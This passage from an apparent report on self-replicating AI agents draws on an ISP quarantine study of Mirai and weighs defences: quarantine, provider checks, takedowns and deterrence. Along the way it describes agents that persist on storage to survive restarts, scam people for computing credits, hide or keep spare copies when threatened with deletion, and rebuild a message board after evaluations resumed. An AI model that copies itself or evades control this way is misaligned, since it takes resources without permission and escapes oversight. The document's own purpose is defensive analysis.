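More than 87 percent of the devices infected with Mirai were on consumer broadband networks, so internet providers can reach their owners. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a provider contacts them. They worked with a European provider that had several million customers and received a daily list of infected addresses.

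The provider could put a customer's connection in a "walled garden". The walled garden blocked everything except 41 websites, including ones for cleanup tools, email and banking. It also showed the customer a page explaining how to remove the infection. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to no notice for 14 days.

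| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The email made no detectable difference. Quarantine raised the share of customers who got clean from 74 to 92 percent, which left about 3 customers infected instead of 10. If quarantine had no effect, a difference this large in how fast the two groups got clean would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The evidence is decent, but it comes from small groups at one provider.

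Many devices became clean even though their owners got no notice, partly because Mirai stays only in a device's working memory and disappears when somebody switches the device off. On the provider's business network, where customers also got no notice, only 58 percent of devices were clean after two weeks. Çetin and colleagues suspect that businesses restart their devices less often.

An AI replicator would probably be harder to remove. It has to store a model file of several gigabytes, and if that file is on the device's permanent storage, the replicator could start again after a restart. Some customers in the study also mistakenly tried to clean another device by running antivirus software on a PC. Even so, only 5 of 97 customers from an earlier phase had another infection in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't satisfactorily explain why the number was so low, given that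 vulnerable devices in their laboratory were reinfected with Mirai within minutes.

In the formula, the study's 74 percent cleanup in 14 days without quarantine corresponds to an average *m* of 0.096 a day, and the 92 percent cleanup with quarantine corresponds to 0.18. If a replicator would double every three days when nobody removed it, *b* is 0.23. Without quarantine, owners would then have to patch 58 percent of vulnerable devices before the number of copies began to fall. If every infected customer were quarantined, they would have to patch only 22 percent.

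The main difficulty is reaching every infected customer. On a typical day, the provider's list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see on its network. If quarantine reached one infected device in ten and nobody patched anything, the replicator's doubling time would rise only from 5.1 to 5.4 days. With full coverage, it would rise to almost 14 days.

A replicator that divides its model among many devices is more exposed to quarantine, because losing any one device stops it until it finds a replacement. If providers quarantined a random tenth of all the TV boxes, 79 percent of the 15-box groups (1 − 0.9¹⁵) would lose at least one member. Speed also matters, since half the infections in the quarantine group were over within 26 hours, less time than Qwen3.5-9B would need to set itself up on one new host of this kind.

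Çetin and colleagues warn that quarantine will be hard to scale up because internet providers have little incentive to do it. The provider pays for the help desk and annoys its own customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people's networks. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, notes that quarantine works but is costly. Partial cleaning can also favor copies that exploit their hosts more heavily, which is another reason to clean thoroughly or combine cleaning with patching.

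Quarantine is much less effective against text-based replicators. An infected agent on a home computer sends a model company the same ordinary requests as a healthy one, so its address may never appear on a list of infected machines. An agent on a rented server isn't on a home connection, and only the hosting company could isolate it. When the host is a person who posts a persona's manifestos, blocking their internet connection would be clearly disproportionate.

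### Checks by model and cloud providers

Model providers are in the best position to stop text-based replicators. For example, OpenAI's changes to its models largely ended the wave of awakened personas. But an agent can switch providers, so one company's refusal to run it works only if the others cooperate or their models are worse hosts for it.

Cloud companies can stop a weight-based replicator that tries to rent processors by verifying who is paying and investigating sudden changes in use. Cybernews quotes Anthropic's researchers on the possibility of a model that scams people for computing credits, and these checks would help against that. An agent that pays on time from an ordinary-looking account would be much harder to notice, and the checks do nothing against a replicator running on stolen hardware.

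For open-weight models, the last good opportunity to intervene comes before release. According to Canal, nobody has found a robust way to build in safeguards that would keep such a model from acting as a worm, and safeguards are easy to remove. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about two alternatives to immediate open release, which were keeping the model on the company's servers with safeguards and giving selected defenders a four-month head start. The median respondent thought each would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted four months would be long enough, or thought the eventual release would cancel most of the benefit.

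### Coordinated takedowns

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. According to 字母榜, the operators had sold access to the devices and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. Police can disrupt botnets this large because operators usually control a conventional botnet through a small number of servers. Seizing those servers cuts the operators off from the devices, even though the malware may still be on them.

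Whether a takedown would work on an AI replicator depends on its design. If most infected devices take their instructions from elsewhere, as Bailey expects, a takedown could target the machines that send those instructions. The Toronto worm also relied on certain machines, those with graphics processors, but it could install its model on any new one it captured, and its creators stress that taking one point offline would not interrupt its spread. A takedown would have to reach nearly all of these machines at about the same time.

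Text-based replicators have different hubs, such as a shared package server, a code repository or a forum where people post seeds. Closing a hub slows the spread but may not end it. OpenAI's agents built a new message board within a day of the company resuming its evaluations. In most cases, the model provider is a better place to intervene.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to hunt hostile ones, as white blood cells hunt pathogens. These agents could cause harm themselves, as the Welchia worm did when it clogged networks while hunting the Blaster worm. They would need at least permission from the owners of the machines they enter, a limit on their traffic and a reliable way to stop them.

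### Threats against a system that wants nothing

A criminal who disables a clinic's network usually wants something, so the clinic can pay him and the police can threaten him with prison. Neither option is available when a replicator fills the clinic's connection by accident, because it makes no demands and can't be deterred by punishment. If nobody controls the replicator, nobody can call it off either.

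Ordinary security measures can protect a clinic better against a parasitic AI system than against a deliberate attacker, as long as easier hosts are available. An attacker who wants to hurt that clinic will keep looking for a way in, while a parasitic system that just needs processors may do as well on another organization's computers.

Some agents might still weigh the consequences of copying themselves. Good monitoring could deter them without any threat of punishment, because it makes copying less likely to be worthwhile. Threatening to delete an agent could even backfire, because an agent that needs to keep running to achieve its goal would have more reason to hide or keep spare copies. If an agent had simply miscounted its copies, monitoring would also help people find the extra ones.

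Punishment may deter people from releasing replicators, but Morris's conviction did not stop later hackers from releasing worms. Halstead and Righetti report that hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security later made such attacks much harder, and states carried out the recent major ones. Difficulty seems to have deterred amateurs more than fear of punishment did, so amateur attacks may increase again if AI makes the work easier.

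Penalties should work better on companies, which can weigh a fine against the cost of a safeguard. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the Hugging Face attack was a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. If he is right, liability for careless testing would give the people who can isolate the agents a reason to do it properly, whatever the agents were trying to do.
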